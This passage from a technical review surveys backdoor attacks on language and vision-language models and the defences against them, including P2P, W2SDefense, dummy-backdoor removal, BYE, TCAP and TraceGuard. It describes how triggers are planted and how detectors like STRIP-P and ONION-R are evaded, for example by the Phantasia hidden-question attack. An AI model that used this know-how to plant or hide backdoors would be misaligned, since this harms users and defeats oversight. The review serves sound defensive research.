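PDB's rule gives some protection here that P2P's doesn't. If the attacker's trigger still makes a PDB model output the target label, reversing the rule turns it into a different label. P2P's rule turns the new version of the target back into the target, and a malicious sentence after a harmless prefix is still malicious. But if a P2P model gave an old label, or a summary without the prefix, the user would know that something had overridden the prompt and could reject the output.

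Another problem is that the published algorithm draws the subset from the same data that may be poisoned. Suppose 200 of 10,000 training examples are poisoned and the defender copies a quarter of the 10,000. About 50 of the 2,500 copies will have the label 4 and contain both "mn" and the prompt. These copies teach the model to answer 4 when both appear. The poisoning rate among the copies is 2%, the same rate that made the original attack work on more than 90% of inputs.

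Yet the measured rates are low, possibly because the subset in the experiments was clean. Another part of the paper describes such reserved examples as written by a language model or collected online. A clean subset would also make it easier to explain why the ASR on SST-2 stayed below 10% as the researchers increased the number of poisoned examples. A defender with a source of clean examples is in a much better position than one who has only the suspect data. The printed formula for the training loss is also confusing, because it puts the prompt on every example, including the poisoned ones.

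The choice of new labels seems to matter a little. In the main SST-2 tests, the labels were numbers. When the old labels were "negative" and "positive" and the new ones were "bad" and "good", the average ASR over six attacks and two models rose from 7.5% to 10.7%. The model may transfer part of the link between trigger and target to a new label with a similar meaning. An experiment with the prompt but without new labels would show how much the relabelling contributes.

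For summaries, the main uncertainty is the rule for counting successes, which the paper doesn't state. If the output must match the target sentence exactly, the prefix alone could bring the ASR close to zero. "Checked summary: no special concern needed" would not match "no special concern needed", although it would mislead a doctor just as much. If the tester deletes the prefix first or searches for the phrase anywhere in the output, the 0.2% result is much stronger evidence that the defence works. The ROUGE scores don't settle this, because the paper gives no separate score for the triggered reports.

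The tests on Yahoo! Answers, memes and summaries also include no other defence. CRRsum might be an easy case where simpler methods would have worked just as well.

### W2SDefense: unlearning with a small clean teacher

P2P's summary test follows the set-up of an earlier defence from some of the same researchers, *Unlearning Backdoor Attacks for LLMs with Weak-to-Strong Knowledge Distillation* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2024). In that set-up, the model already has a backdoor and the defender has clean training data. Fine-tuning the whole model may take too much compute, so the defender uses LoRA, which often leaves the backdoor in place.

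Their method, W2SDefense, adds a small teacher. The defender fine-tunes all the weights of a small clean model on the task, then trains the large suspect model to imitate it. For classification, the teacher was BERT, with 110 million weights, and the students had 7 or 8 billion. The student minimises

$$\alpha\,l_{\text{task}}+\beta\,l_{\text{output}}+\gamma\,l_{\text{features}}$$

The first part penalises wrong answers on the clean data. The second penalises differences between the two models' output probabilities, and the third penalises the squared distance between their final internal states. An extra layer in the teacher makes its internal state the same length as the student's.

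Most of the benefit seems to come from matching internal states. Against a trigger sentence on SST-2, LoRA on clean data alone left Llama-3 with an ASR of 99.89%. Adding the output penalty lowered this to 84.27%, while adding the feature penalty lowered it to 5.39%. Using both penalties gave 9.13%, so adding the output penalty to the feature penalty didn't help Llama-3, though it did help Qwen-2.5.

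W2SDefense was less reliable with four classes than with two. In the main tests on SST-2 and CR, which have two classes, attacks succeeded at most 18% of the time after the defence was applied. On AG's News, which has four, a syntactic trigger still succeeded 37.6% of the time on Llama-3 and 46.8% on Vicuna, another open chat model.

For CRRsum, the student was Qwen-2.5 and the teacher was a smaller model of the same design. LoRA alone left an ASR of 95.62%. W2SDefense lowered it to 0.19%, and the ROUGE-1 score was 59.10. On the arithmetic task, the remaining ASR was about 3%.

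In the W2SDefense paper, the target for summaries is "no special concern needed", a false reassurance that could hide a serious finding. Zhao and colleagues define the ASR only as the share of triggered inputs for which the model outputs the target, so it is unclear whether the phrase must be the whole summary or only part of it. Some healthy patients' reports might deserve a summary containing that phrase, so a simple phrase search could count correct summaries as successful attacks. An ASR of 0.19% suggests either that such reports are rare in the test set or that the scoring rule is stricter than a phrase search.

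W2SDefense and P2P end with almost the same ASR on summaries, but W2SDefense repairs a downloaded model using trustworthy data, while P2P is for training on suspect data when the starting model can be trusted. Neither was tested against a backdoor that slants the summary or inserts a false figure that changes from one report to the next.

### Planting a backdoor in order to remove it

P2P keeps its harmless backdoor in place while the model is in use. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues, 2026) instead plants a backdoor and then removes it through further training, to try to remove the attacker's backdoor too.

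Most of their experiments concern backdoors that make a chat model answer harmful requests. The defender knows the attacker's aim but not the trigger. First, the defender fine-tunes the model to comply with 200 harmful requests that contain a dummy trigger, "BadMagic", and to refuse harmful requests without it. Then they fine-tune the model to refuse 200 requests that contain "BadMagic". The two stages together took less than nine minutes on one graphics processor. A defender who trains the model on suspect data can also mix the dummy examples into that data.

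The method depends on the two backdoors using some of the same internal machinery. To test this, Iwahana and colleagues measured how much a trigger changes the activations, the numbers that each layer of the model computes. For layer $\ell$ and trigger $t$, the average change over a set of inputs is

$$\text{TAC}_\ell(t)=\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x\in D}\big(h_\ell(x\text{ with }t)-h_\ell(x)\big)$$

where $h_\ell$ stands for the activations. Two triggers of the same kind, such as two writing styles, changed the middle and later layers in nearly the same direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to 1.0. For triggers of different kinds, the similarity was often 0.6 to 0.8.

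These figures might be high only because both triggers lead to similar harmful answers. The researchers therefore looked for prompts where the two triggers led to clearly different answers. They found only four out of 99, but the similarity remained high on those four. They also compared the triggers with a jailbreak string. On 16 prompts where all three produced similar answers, the two backdoors resembled each other more than either resembled the jailbreak. The samples are small, and the model had learned both backdoors in the same training run, which could itself have led them to rely on the same mechanisms.

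The removal experiments are stronger evidence. The table gives the ASR on Llama-3.1-8B when the defender received a finished model. "Safe fine-tuning" means training the model, without a dummy trigger, to refuse harmful requests. The BEEAR defence disturbs the model's internal activations and trains it to stay safe anyway.

| Attacker's trigger | No defence | Safe fine-tuning | CROW | BEEAR | Dummy backdoor |
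|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random string | 83.84% | 57.58% | 75.76% | 8.08% | 1.01% |
| Shakespearean style | 92.93% | 87.88% | 90.91% | 58.59% | 7.07% |
| Unusual syntax | 77.78% | 24.24% | 76.77% | 16.16% | 2.02% |

Safe fine-tuning is the most useful comparison, because it shows that extra training on refusals can't explain the whole effect. CROW, which had worked well against fixed insults, hardly affected these backdoors. BEEAR did reasonably well on two triggers, but for the random string it reduced the model's helpfulness score from 5.30 to 1.59 out of 10. The dummy method left helpfulness about the same on Llama and lowered it by roughly half a point on Mistral. It also worked when the attacker had planted three triggers in one model.

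Success rates for style triggers should be compared with a clean model's rate on the same requests. Another test used a rewrite in the style of the Bible as the dummy trigger. Before the defender had planted anything, models with other backdoors failed to refuse between 72% and 86% of harmful requests in that style. The rewriting evidently gets past the refusals, or past the keyword search that detects them. Some of the 92.93% for Shakespearean style may have the same cause.

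One test used GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, with an attacker's trigger that made the models answer wrongly. Removing the dummy backdoor raised Llama's accuracy on problems with the trigger from 2% to 70.5%, close to its 72% without a trigger. Qwen-2.5 recovered from 1% to 77.5%. Mistral recovered from 0.5% to 46%, but its accuracy without a trigger fell from 53.5% to 45.5%. These results are much better evidence that the defence restores correct answers than a low ASR is, though each figure comes from only 200 problems.

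The defender has to guess the attacker's aim correctly. When the dummy backdoor made the model insult the user while the attacker's made it answer harmful requests, removing the dummy left an ASR of 62% on Llama, 48% on Qwen-2.5 and 84% on Mistral. When both backdoors produced the same insult, removing the dummy cut the ASR on Mistral to 3% or less. To protect a summariser, a defender might have to plant and remove separate dummies for fixed sentences, slants and false figures. None of the studies described here tested this. False figures would be the hardest to imitate because the right and wrong values differ for every document.

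Lin and colleagues say that Locphylax, a similar defence, requires no knowledge of the attacker's target. They plant two backdoors that make the model reply "What can I say", and add a penalty that pulls together the final-layer activations for the two triggers. The attacker's trigger then tends to produce the same reply. Finally, they retrain the model to respond normally to inputs containing their own triggers. On SST-2, average attack success rates fell to between 3% and 6%.

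These results don't necessarily contradict the failures that occur when the planted backdoor and the attacker's have different aims. In the SST-2 example, the aims are similar because all the backdoors produce short fixed phrases. Lin and colleagues also tested a backdoor that begins with a refusal and then gives a harmful answer, and reduced its ASR to zero on two models. However, they used just 26 samples, and ordinary fine-tuning had already reduced the rate to 8% on Qwen-2.5 and 35% on Mistral.

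### Whether different backdoors share features

In *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026) looked for mechanisms shared by backdoors with different aims. They used sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a model's activations as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at any time. For each backdoor, they ran a clean model and a backdoored copy on the same triggered prompts and picked the ten features whose activity differed most between the two.

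They began with three backdoors in Qwen3-8B. One made it answer harmful requests, another made it write "WE ARE WATCHING YOU", and the third made it refuse to help without a password. Five features appeared in the top ten for at least two of these backdoors. Each top ten was drawn from about 65,000 features, so random choice would almost never produce even one match.

The matches could still come from fine-tuning in general rather than from the backdoor, since fine-tuning also changed the backdoored copies in ways unrelated to any trigger. Fine-tuning another copy of the clean model without a backdoor would show whether the same five features still change.

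Mahmoud and colleagues then tested what the features do. If $h$ is the model's activations and $d_i$ the direction that belongs to feature $i$, they replaced $h$ with

$$h'=h+\alpha\,d_i$$

A negative $\alpha$ suppresses the feature and a positive one strengthens it. Suppressing one feature reduced the ASR by 96% for a backdoor that changed sentiment labels and by 79% for one that gave unsafe advice when the prompt named a certain country. Suppressing another feature eliminated a refusal backdoor but had no effect on the sentiment one. The features were selected without using any of these three backdoors, so the result is evidence of overlap between backdoors, though no single feature controlled all three.

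Strengthening the features on clean prompts gave less specific results. Each of the five features produced the attacker's sentiment label on 65% to 91% of untriggered reviews. With only two labels, any strong disturbance might push the model towards one of them, and testing randomly chosen features would help rule this out. The suppression results have a similar weakness, since a disturbed model can miss the target without giving the correct answer.

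The features were only moderately useful for detection. A classifier trained on one backdoor and applied to others reached an average AUROC of 0.60 to 0.81 (0.5 is chance), depending on the model. BEAT does much better but covers only backdoors that switch off refusals.

Suppressing the features during training was more effective. The method, an existing technique called concept ablation fine-tuning, discourages the model from using chosen directions while it learns. On Qwen3-8B, the ASR fell from 95% to 3% for harmful requests, from 89% to 2% for the country backdoor and from 100% to 9% for sentiment. Refusal backdoors were harder to prevent, probably because they use the same mechanisms as legitimate refusals. On Gemma-3-4B, the ASR for the country backdoor fell only from 32% to 29%.

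Accuracy on the multiple-choice test MMLU was similar with and without the technique. But the two larger Qwen models scored about 25% either way, no better than guessing, so their scores cannot show whether the technique harmed them.

A backdoor may have several parts, which could explain how different triggers can share features while a dummy backdoor must still have the same aim as the attacker's. The shared features may switch the model out of its normal behaviour, while other parts produce the insult or the harmful answer. Retraining the model on one dummy trigger might mostly change the parts that produce the output. The studies used different models and methods, so this remains a guess.

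Some backdoors depend little on the shared features. When Mahmoud and colleagues planted the sentiment backdoor by editing weights directly, the best feature reduced the ASR by only 42%. They also trained a backdoor without any explicit malicious answers, using data that paired content about Israel with dates in 2027 and unrelated dishes with earlier years. The model then favoured Israel in answers to unrelated questions dated 2027, for example when asked for the world's best intelligence agency. The five shared features had no reliable effect on this bias, but two other features, both specific to Hebrew text and Israel, did control it.

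## Images paired with text

In a model that reads images together with text, a trigger can be a patch in the picture, a word in the question, or a combination that works only when both are present. A defence that examines only the image or only the text can miss the trigger. ONION, for example, deletes odd words from a question but does not check the picture.

A vision-language model takes images and text as input and produces text. Most current ones have three parts. An image encoder turns the picture into a few hundred vectors, a projection layer converts those vectors into the form the language model uses for words, and the language model processes the picture and the text as one sequence of tokens.

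### Backdoors with two keys

Walmer, Sikka and colleagues (2021) believed their paper, *Dual-Key Multimodal Backdoors for Visual Question Answering*, was the first study of backdoors in models with more than one kind of input. In visual question answering, the model receives a picture and a question and replies in a word or two. In their main example, the two keys that trigger the backdoor are a small patch in the middle of the picture and the word "consider" at the start of the question. The model answers "wallet" when both are present, but should answer normally when only one is.

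Requiring both an image patch and a trigger word makes accidental discovery of the backdoor less likely. If one picture in a thousand happened to resemble the patch and one question in a thousand began with the trigger word, about one input in a million would have both.

The image key was harder to plant because most models of the time received the picture through a separate object detector, which could distort or ignore the patch, while a word always arrived intact. When the poisoned examples all contained both keys, the models learned only the word, which then activated the backdoor on its own at least 98% of the time. Walmer and colleagues added examples that had only one key and the correct answer, and designed a patch that the detector would reliably pick up. With 1% of the data poisoned, the backdoor worked 98.3% of the time with both keys, 1.1% with the word alone and 0.2% with the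 patch alone.

Those low single-key rates are a serious problem for trigger inversion. A defender who tries "consider" on questions about ordinary pictures sees almost no effect and moves on to the next word. Searching for the word and the image patch together means considering 24 million pairs, if there are 24,000 candidate words and 1,000 candidate patches.

Cleaning the input should be easier, though, because removing either key is enough to stop the attack. A filter could either delete "consider" or blur the patch. Walmer and colleagues tested neither inversion nor cleaning, so both points are predictions.

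They tested whether a backdoor can be detected from a model's weights. They built TrojVQA, a set of 840 models, of which 240 were clean, 240 had dual-key backdoors and 360 had single-key backdoors. They summarised the weights of each model's last layer as a histogram and trained simple classifiers to separate clean models from backdoored ones. The AUROC, which is 0.5 for guessing, was 0.54 and 0.60 for the two kinds of dual-key backdoor and between 0.53 and 0.61 for the single-key ones. These figures are optimistic because each is the best result from seven classifiers. Results for individual model designs ranged from 0.5 to a perfect 1.0, but each was based on only 24 models.

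The method found neither dual-key backdoors nor ordinary ones, so it showed no difference in how hard they are to find. The result is mostly of historical interest now that the language model takes image tokens directly as input.

### Labels, short answers and captions

The way to count successful attacks depends more on the model's output than on the number of input channels. If the model sorts image-text pairs into fixed classes, as in P2P's test on Hateful Memes, the measures for text classifiers still apply, including the error floor.

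Even when a model's short answers don't come from a fixed list, an answer can match the attacker's target by accident. Walmer and colleagues therefore count a triggered question as a success only if none of the ten people who answered it gave the target answer. They also chose a target, "wallet", that a model is unlikely to give by mistake. A model that always answered "wallet" would score about 0.002% accuracy on their test questions, compared with 24% for one that always answered "yes". If the target were "yes", many of the counted successes would be ordinary mistakes.

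Captions are the hardest of the three because one picture can have many good captions. As with summaries, the tester therefore needs a rule for recognising the target.

*BackdoorVLM* (2025) is a benchmark of 12 attacks with five objectives, and it covers short answers, captions and longer replies. It was tested on LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2.5-VL, two open models with about 7 billion weights each. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) for a single trigger word and for a small patch of visual noise, with about 1% of the training data poisoned. Each pair of figures lists LLaVA first, then Qwen.

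| Objective | What counts as a success | Trigger word | Image patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted refusal | The output is exactly one fixed refusal | 100% / 99.9% | 0% / 5.2% |
| Malicious injection | The output ends with one fixed phrase | 100% / 100% | 0% / 0% |
| Jailbreak | The answer to a harmful request opens with a set phrase of agreement | 99.7% / 100% | 32.3% / 37.2% |
| Concept substitution | The answer says "banana" where it should say "car" | 73.0% / 77.5% | 17.1% / 19.9% |
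| Perceptual hijack | The answer describes the Mona Lisa, whatever the picture | 98.4% / 99.0% | 0.6% / 3.0% |

The patch seems to do best at jailbreaks, but little of that success comes from a backdoor. The same LLaVA model scored 26.1% without the patch, and untouched LLaVA scored 35.6%. The scoring rule is also crude, since it counts replies that open with the right phrase but give no harmful information, and misses harmful replies that open differently.

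Triggers placed in images can still be effective. A faint picture of Hello Kitty blended over the whole image produced the refusal 97.3% of the time on LLaVA and 64.3% on Qwen. Raising the poisoning rate to 5% also increased the small patch's success rate on LLaVA from 0% to 99.3%.

When the training data contained both an image trigger and a text trigger, the models again learned mostly the text trigger. In the simplest two-trigger attack on LLaVA, the refusal always appeared with both triggers or with the word alone, and never with the patch alone. Adding one-trigger examples to the training data, as Walmer and colleagues had done, worked much better on Qwen than on LLaVA. On Qwen, the refusal rate fell to 9.8% with the word alone and reached 93.6% with both triggers. On LLaVA, the rates were 79.1% and 81.7%, so the patch still contributed almost nothing.

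A tester who reports only the attack success rate with both triggers present can't tell a dual-key backdoor from a text backdoor with an image patch that has no effect. A defence that handles only text should work against many of these multimodal backdoors.

The caption scores in *BackdoorVLM* need a different baseline. Untouched Qwen scored 37.6 on CIDEr, and the backdoored versions scored about 138. The backdoored versions scored higher because fine-tuning, not the poison, had taught them the short style of the reference captions, which CIDEr rewards. To measure how much the backdoor harms caption quality, a tester would need to compare them with a model that had the same fine-tuning without the poison.

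### The same defence on pictures, text and sound

*BackdoorVLM* tests no defences. In *BackdoorMBTI*, Yu, Xie and colleagues (2025) compare seven defences across images, text and audio, but they use a separate classifier for each kind of data and never pair an image with text. The benchmark can therefore show whether a defence still works on another kind of data, but not whether it works on images and text together.

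The table shows three defences against rare-token or patch triggers. Without a defence, the attack succeeded 94.9% of the time on images and 99.8% on text. Anti-backdoor learning is meant to isolate suspicious examples during training and unlearn them, and fine-pruning removes parts of the network before fine-tuning it.

| Defence | Images (10 classes): clean accuracy / ASR / triggered inputs correct | Film reviews (2 classes): clean accuracy / ASR / triggered inputs correct |
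|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on clean data | 78.4% / 3.5% / 75.4% | 79.6% / 17.8% / 82.2% |
| Fine-pruning | 70.2% / 2.4% / 24.2% | 50.9% / 0% / 100% |
| Anti-backdoor learning | 54.1% / 0% / 61.2% | 49.0% / 100% / 0% |

Fine-pruning made the text model useless, despite an ASR of 0% and perfect restoration. Clean accuracy was 50.9% on two classes, so the model was evidently giving every review the same label, which happened not to be the target. In other runs, the model always gave the target label, and ASR was 100%. Yu and colleagues explain that their pruning works on a kind of layer that BERT doesn't have. On images, fine-pruning almost eliminated predictions of the target label on triggered inputs, but it restored the correct label for only a quarter of them.

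Plain fine-tuning transferred best. I would be slower than Yu and colleagues to call the detectors promising.

 

Activation clustering, which groups training examples by the model's internal state, caught 45% of the poisoned images. I estimate from the published scores that only 9% of the images it flagged were poisoned, about the same share as in the whole dataset, so picking images at random would have worked about as well. STRIP caught 99% of the reviews with a trigger token, but about four in five of the reviews it flagged were clean.

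### Filtering by where the model looks

Many companies let customers fine-tune a vision-language model on their own images, questions and answers. The provider has the whole training set but doesn't know which examples are poisoned and has no clean set for comparison. Two recent filters try to detect poisoned examples using the model's attention weights, which determine how much each earlier token contributes to the next one.

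Rong, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Cleaning without External Guidance in MLLM Fine-tuning*, noticed that a small patch draws attention away from the rest of the picture. Their method, BYE, first fine-tunes the model on the suspect data, backdoor included, and then runs it on every training example. At each layer $l$ it takes the attention $a_t$ that the first output token pays to each of the $T$ image tokens, averaged over the layer's attention heads, and computes the entropy

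$$H^{(l)}=-\sum_{t=1}^{T}a_t^{(l)}\log a_t^{(l)}$$

LLaVA-1.5 uses 576 image tokens. Attention spread evenly over all of them has an entropy of 6.36, while attention split evenly between four has an entropy of 1.39. In a square picture, the black square used in the main tests covers roughly four tokens, so a strong collapse of attention onto the square should be easy to see.

Some layers show the collapse and others don't. For each layer, BYE fits two bell curves to the entropies of all the examples and keeps the layer if the curves are far enough apart:

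$$\frac{|\mu_1-\mu_2|}{\sqrt{\sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2}}\geq 2$$

It averages each example's entropy over the layers it kept, again splits the examples into two groups, and deletes the low-entropy group. The provider then trains a fresh copy of the model on the remaining examples.

In the tests, 10% of the examples were poisoned, and the poisoned ones all had the same target, "Backdoor Attack!". Precision is the share of deleted examples that were poisoned, and recall is the share of poisoned examples that BYE deleted.

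| Dataset | LLaVA-1.5: precision / recall | ASR after retraining | InternVL2.5: precision / recall | ASR after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ScienceQA (multiple choice) | 98.8% / 94.7% | 0.05% | 92.4% / 97.9% | 8.97% |
| IconQA (diagrams, multiple choice) | 99.9% / 86.4% | 0% | 98.9% / 91.0% | 6.87% |
| RSVQA (satellite images, short answers) | 99.8% / 99.4% | 0% | 99.1% / 99.8% | 7.18% |
| Flickr30k (captions) | 95.8% / 80.3% | 1.40% | 95.7% / 82.0% | 12.40% |

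Captions had the lowest recall on both models. The InternVL results are odd because BYE missed only about two of 1,000 poisoned examples on RSVQA, yet the attack still worked 7% of the time. With LLaVA on Flickr30k, BYE missed about 200, and the attack worked 1.4% of the time. Ordinary mistakes can't explain the 7%, because no clean model answers a question about a satellite image with "Backdoor Attack!".

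Rong and colleagues also spread several patches over each picture to weaken the collapse. Precision fell to 79% and recall to 89%, but the ASR stayed at about 1%. However, all their triggers were patches, and a trigger spread over the whole picture should not concentrate the model's attention on one spot.

### Filtering by how attention divides between the parts of the input

Liu, Fang and Cong (2026), in *TCAP*, tried BYE on such triggers and on newer models, and it failed badly. With LLaVA-NeXT and a blended image as the trigger, BYE deleted nearly all the clean ScienceQA examples and kept most of the poisoned ones. The model trained on the remaining data got no ordinary questions right and gave the attacker's answer every time. Even with patches as triggers, BYE deleted about two-thirds of the clean data on Qwen3-VL, though it also caught almost every poisoned example.

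TCAP ignores where in the picture the attention goes. It adds up the attention to each of three parts of the input, namely the system instructions (the fixed text that tells the model its role), the image and the user's question. For each attention head $h$ in layer $l$, this gives

$$\boldsymbol{\alpha}^{l,h}=(\alpha_{\text{sys}},\,\alpha_{\text{vis}},\,\alpha_{\text{txt}}),\qquad \alpha_c=\sum_{i\in S_c}a_i$$

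where $S_c$ is the set of tokens in part $c$. In a few heads in the later layers, a trigger changes the split sharply. A head that normally gives half its attention to the instructions might give them a tenth and move the rest to the image. Other heads do the reverse.

The defender doesn't know which heads react, so TCAP scores each one. It fits a mixture of one to five bell curves to the share of the head's attention that goes to the system instructions, which an attacker who can only submit training examples can't alter. It then divides the curves into a large group, presumably clean, and a small suspicious one, and scores the head higher the less the two groups overlap. The highest-scoring heads vote on every example. Some heads are more reliable than others, so TCAP weights their votes with a 1979 statistical method for combining observers who make different kinds of error.

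The table compares the two filters on ScienceQA with Qwen3-VL. A tenth of the data is poisoned, so random deletion would give a precision of 10%.

| Image trigger | BYE: precision / recall | TCAP: precision / recall |
|---|---|---|
| Small patch | 14.5% / 99.9% | 97.2% / 95.7% |
| Blended image | 9.3% / 54.2% | 97.2% / 93.0% |
| Faint wave pattern | 5.7% / 34.2% | 97.6% / 78.1% |
| Slight warping | 9.7% / 59.7% | 97.1% / 90.0% |
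| Change in image frequencies | 10.1% / 60.0% | 88.3% / 78.2% |

After retraining, the blended trigger worked at most 6.2% of the time in 14 of 15 combinations of model and dataset. The exception was Qwen3-VL on ScienceQA, the one in the table, where 15.6% of attacks still succeeded although TCAP had removed 93% of the poison.

TCAP also works on text triggers without any change. It found every example with the prefix "Hello!" on all three models. Against a syntactic trigger, it did very well on Qwen3-VL, but on InternVL2.5 the attack still succeeded 24% of the time. These tests put the trigger in either the image or the text. A dual-key trigger might move attention towards the image and the question together, and it is not known whether the same heads would react.

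The method's performance depends heavily on which heads it uses and on the number of bell curves per head. On Qwen3-VL, the F1 score fell from 95 to 11 when Liu and colleagues used heads from all layers instead of the later ones, and from 95 to 54 when they used exactly two bell curves per head.

Both filters examine attention only at the first output token, which suits attacks whose target output begins there. An attack that gives a normal answer and adds a phrase at the end, like the malicious injection in *BackdoorVLM*, might leave the first token's attention almost unchanged, so both filters could miss it.

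The test is also limited by its obvious target output. When a tenth of the answers in a science quiz read "Backdoor Attack!", a provider can find them by sorting the answers by frequency. The experiments show that triggers leave a trace in attention, but they don't show that the trace remains when the target is less obvious.

### Filtering by agreement between rankings

Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026) argue in *TraceGuard* that a small set of poisoned examples has to push the model repeatedly in the same direction to have any effect, and that this repetition leaves patterns in the data that the attacker can't remove without weakening the attack. TraceGuard looks for these patterns before any training, using public models that turn images and texts into vectors.

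It computes six features for every image-text pair. One finds the ten pictures most similar to picture $x_i$ and checks whether their texts resemble its own:

$$S_{x\to y}(i)=\frac1k\sum_{j\in\mathcal{N}(i)}\langle e_y(y_i),\,e_y(y_j)\rangle$$

Here $\mathcal{N}(i)$ is the set of similar pictures, $k$ is 10 and $e_y$ gives the vector for a text. A photograph of a car with a caption about bananas scores low, because the captions of similar photographs are about cars. Another feature makes the same comparison starting from the texts, and two more measure other mismatches between the neighbourhoods. The remaining two measure how often the most common phrase in a text recurs in the whole dataset, and how much better the text fits its neighbours when one phrase is deleted.

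No single feature exposes every attack, so TraceGuard combines the six features into five rankings from most to least suspicious. It then counts how many times each example appears in the top 10% of a ranking. The average count across the dataset is necessarily about 0.5, so an example with a count of four or five stands out.

To decide how much to delete, it takes the top share $p$ of one ranking and computes the contrast $c$, the average count inside that group minus the average outside. It then chooses the $p$ that maximises

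$$p\,(c-2)$$

Suppose the top 5% have an average count of 4 and the top 10% have an average of 3. The contrasts are then 3.68 and 2.78, and the scores are 0.084 and 0.078, so TraceGuard picks the top 5%. It then looks for uncommon phrases that the selected examples share, and can use them to add lower-ranked examples or drop ones that don't fit.

Across 19 attacks, TraceGuard deleted an average of 98.4% of the poisoned examples and 5.4% of the clean ones. The best competing filter deleted 46.9% of the poisoned examples and 23% of the clean ones. Only nine of the attacks target vision-language models that write text, and on those TraceGuard deleted an average of 97.9% of the poisoned examples and 6.3% of the clean ones. On one of the nine, a concept-guided attack, the ASR fell from 68% to zero.

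High recall did not always stop the attack. ToxicTextCLIP, which attacks a model that matches pictures with texts, had a success rate (ASR) of 93.1% before TraceGuard removed 91% of its poison and 94.0% after. In a separate check, the ASR was 79% when only the examples TraceGuard had found were deleted and 1.6% when all the poison was deleted, so the tenth that TraceGuard missed was enough to keep the backdoor working.

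Li and colleagues also report other failures. For one attack tested at several poisoning rates, TraceGuard missed the poison at every rate below 5%, whereas many attacks in *BackdoorVLM* need only 1%. In one case, an attacker who knew the method and used two different wordings for the target cut recall to 13% and raised the ASR after filtering from 1.6% to 16.5%. In another case, a stronger disguise cut recall to 1% but also reduced the ASR without the defence from 87% to 8%, which is the trade-off their argument predicts.

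TraceGuard deletes examples even from clean data. If no group stands out, it still removes the smallest share it considers. It deleted 5% to 10% of clean datasets from a single source and 20% of a clean mixture of sources. A provider who ran it on every customer's data would discard good examples most of the time, and probably the unusual ones.

### Training on two versions of each picture

A provider can also keep all the data and change the training. In *A Patch-based Cross-view Regularized Framework for Backdoor Defense*, Fang, Wang and colleagues (2026) make a second version of every training picture by covering, inserting or replacing a small area at random, and leave the question unchanged. A normal caption may change slightly between the two versions, but a backdoored one stays the same because the trigger determines it. STRIP relies on the same difference when it checks inputs.

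One part of their training loss keeps the model's internal features $\phi$ similar for the two versions, so that no small area of the picture can dominate:

$$L_{\text{patch}}=\frac1B\sum_{b=1}^{B}\lVert\phi(x_b)-\phi(\tilde x_b)\rVert^2$$

Here $B$ is the number of examples in a training batch, and $x_b$ and $\tilde x_b$ are the two versions of one input. Another part pushes the output probabilities for the two versions apart, which discourages the model from learning a fixed response. A third part stops the probabilities from concentrating on a few words.

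The method is meant for poisoning rates of around 5% or less, where a batch may contain one poisoned example or none. Fang and colleagues report that it lowered attack success rates with little loss of quality in tests with three models, two tasks and six attacks.

The part that pushes outputs apart is worrying because it also applies to clean examples, and a good model should give the same answer when a random square covers part of the sky. I expect the method to suit captions better than short answers to questions like "Is there a road?", because a caption's wording can vary somewhat and still be correct. The method also changes only the picture, so a text trigger is equally present in both versions.

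### Checking captions for fixed sentences

A company that has downloaded a finished model can check its outputs, even though it can't filter the training data. In *Phantasia*, Tran and Nguyen (2026) adapted STRIP and ONION to do this for vision-language models and found that well-known attacks were much easier to detect than their inventors had suggested.

STRIP-P blends the picture with other images, as STRIP does, and generates text for five blended versions. Because a caption has no short list of label probabilities, STRIP-P measures how much the perplexity of the five texts varies. If the captions for a clean picture have perplexities of 22, 35, 51, 30 and 64, their variance is about 229. A backdoor that produces the same sentence every time gives five equal perplexities and a variance of zero. STRIP-P separated nearly all triggered pictures from clean ones for two attacks, AnyDoor and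 Shadowcast.

Perplexity doesn't measure a text's meaning, so two unrelated captions can have the same value. Short answers would cause more trouble, because a clean model may well answer "yes" to all five versions of a picture, and STRIP-P would then flag it.

ONION-R applies ONION to the output instead of the input, and repeats the deletion until the words' suspicion scores look like those of an ordinary sentence. Repetition is needed because the inserted text is usually a phrase, and deleting one word leaves the others. TrojVLM and VLOOD both insert a fixed phrase into an otherwise normal answer. ONION-R lowered the ASR of TrojVLM from 98.2% to 1.8% and that of VLOOD from 93.2% to 2.9%. But if an attack counts as successful only when the whole phrase appears, deleting a single word would be enough to produce these figures, and a reader might still see most of the attacker's message.

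Tran and Nguyen then built an attack that neither check should catch. In Phantasia, the trigger makes the model answer a question that the attacker chose instead of the one the user asked. If $G(x,\tau)$ is the picture $x$ with the trigger $\tau$, $q$ the user's question and $q_t$ the attacker's, the aim is

$$f(G(x,\tau),\,q)=f(x,\,q_t)$$

Tran and Nguyen's example is a driving system that should name the closest object but names the second closest. The answer depends on the picture, so it changes when other images are blended in, and STRIP-P treats that variation as a sign of a clean model. The answer is also a natural sentence, with no odd phrase for ONION-R to delete. Tran and Nguyen report that the attack keeps a high success rate under several defences.

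To evade STRIP-P, the attacker has to choose a hidden question that makes sense for almost any picture. If the question asks which sport people are playing, most pictures contain no sport, so the model keeps giving the same kind of refusal, which STRIP-P can detect.

Counting successes also takes more care, because the tester needs the right answer to the hidden question for every picture and has to leave out pictures where both questions have the same answer. A judge with access to the picture and the user's question could notice that the reply is wrong, but a single wrong reply looks like an ordinary mistake. The evidence of a backdoor is that such mistakes become common when the trigger is present.

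### When success is a missing word

*Concept-Guided Backdoor Attack* (2025) includes a target that turns the usual count around: the attack succeeds if a word is absent. Suppose the attacker wants captions never to mention cats. Then

$$\text{ASR}=\frac{\#\{\text{pictures of cats whose caption lacks "cat"}\}}{\#\{\text{pictures of cats}\}}$$

Clean models often leave things out of captions. If a clean model mentions the cat in 85% of these pictures, the error floor is 15%, and a defence that lowers the ASR to 18% has removed nearly all of the backdoor's effect. The floor also depends on caption length, since a ten-word limit will make even a clean model omit some cats.

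If a defence damages a model so that it returns blank captions, the attack success rate (ASR) is zero for an inserted phrase but 100% for a suppressed word. A caption that uses a synonym also counts as a successful suppression, since "a kitten on a sofa" lacks the word "cat". With concept substitution in *BackdoorVLM*, ASR can instead make a defence look better than it is. If the defended model calls the car "a piece of fruit", the caption is still wrong but the attack no longer counts as a success.

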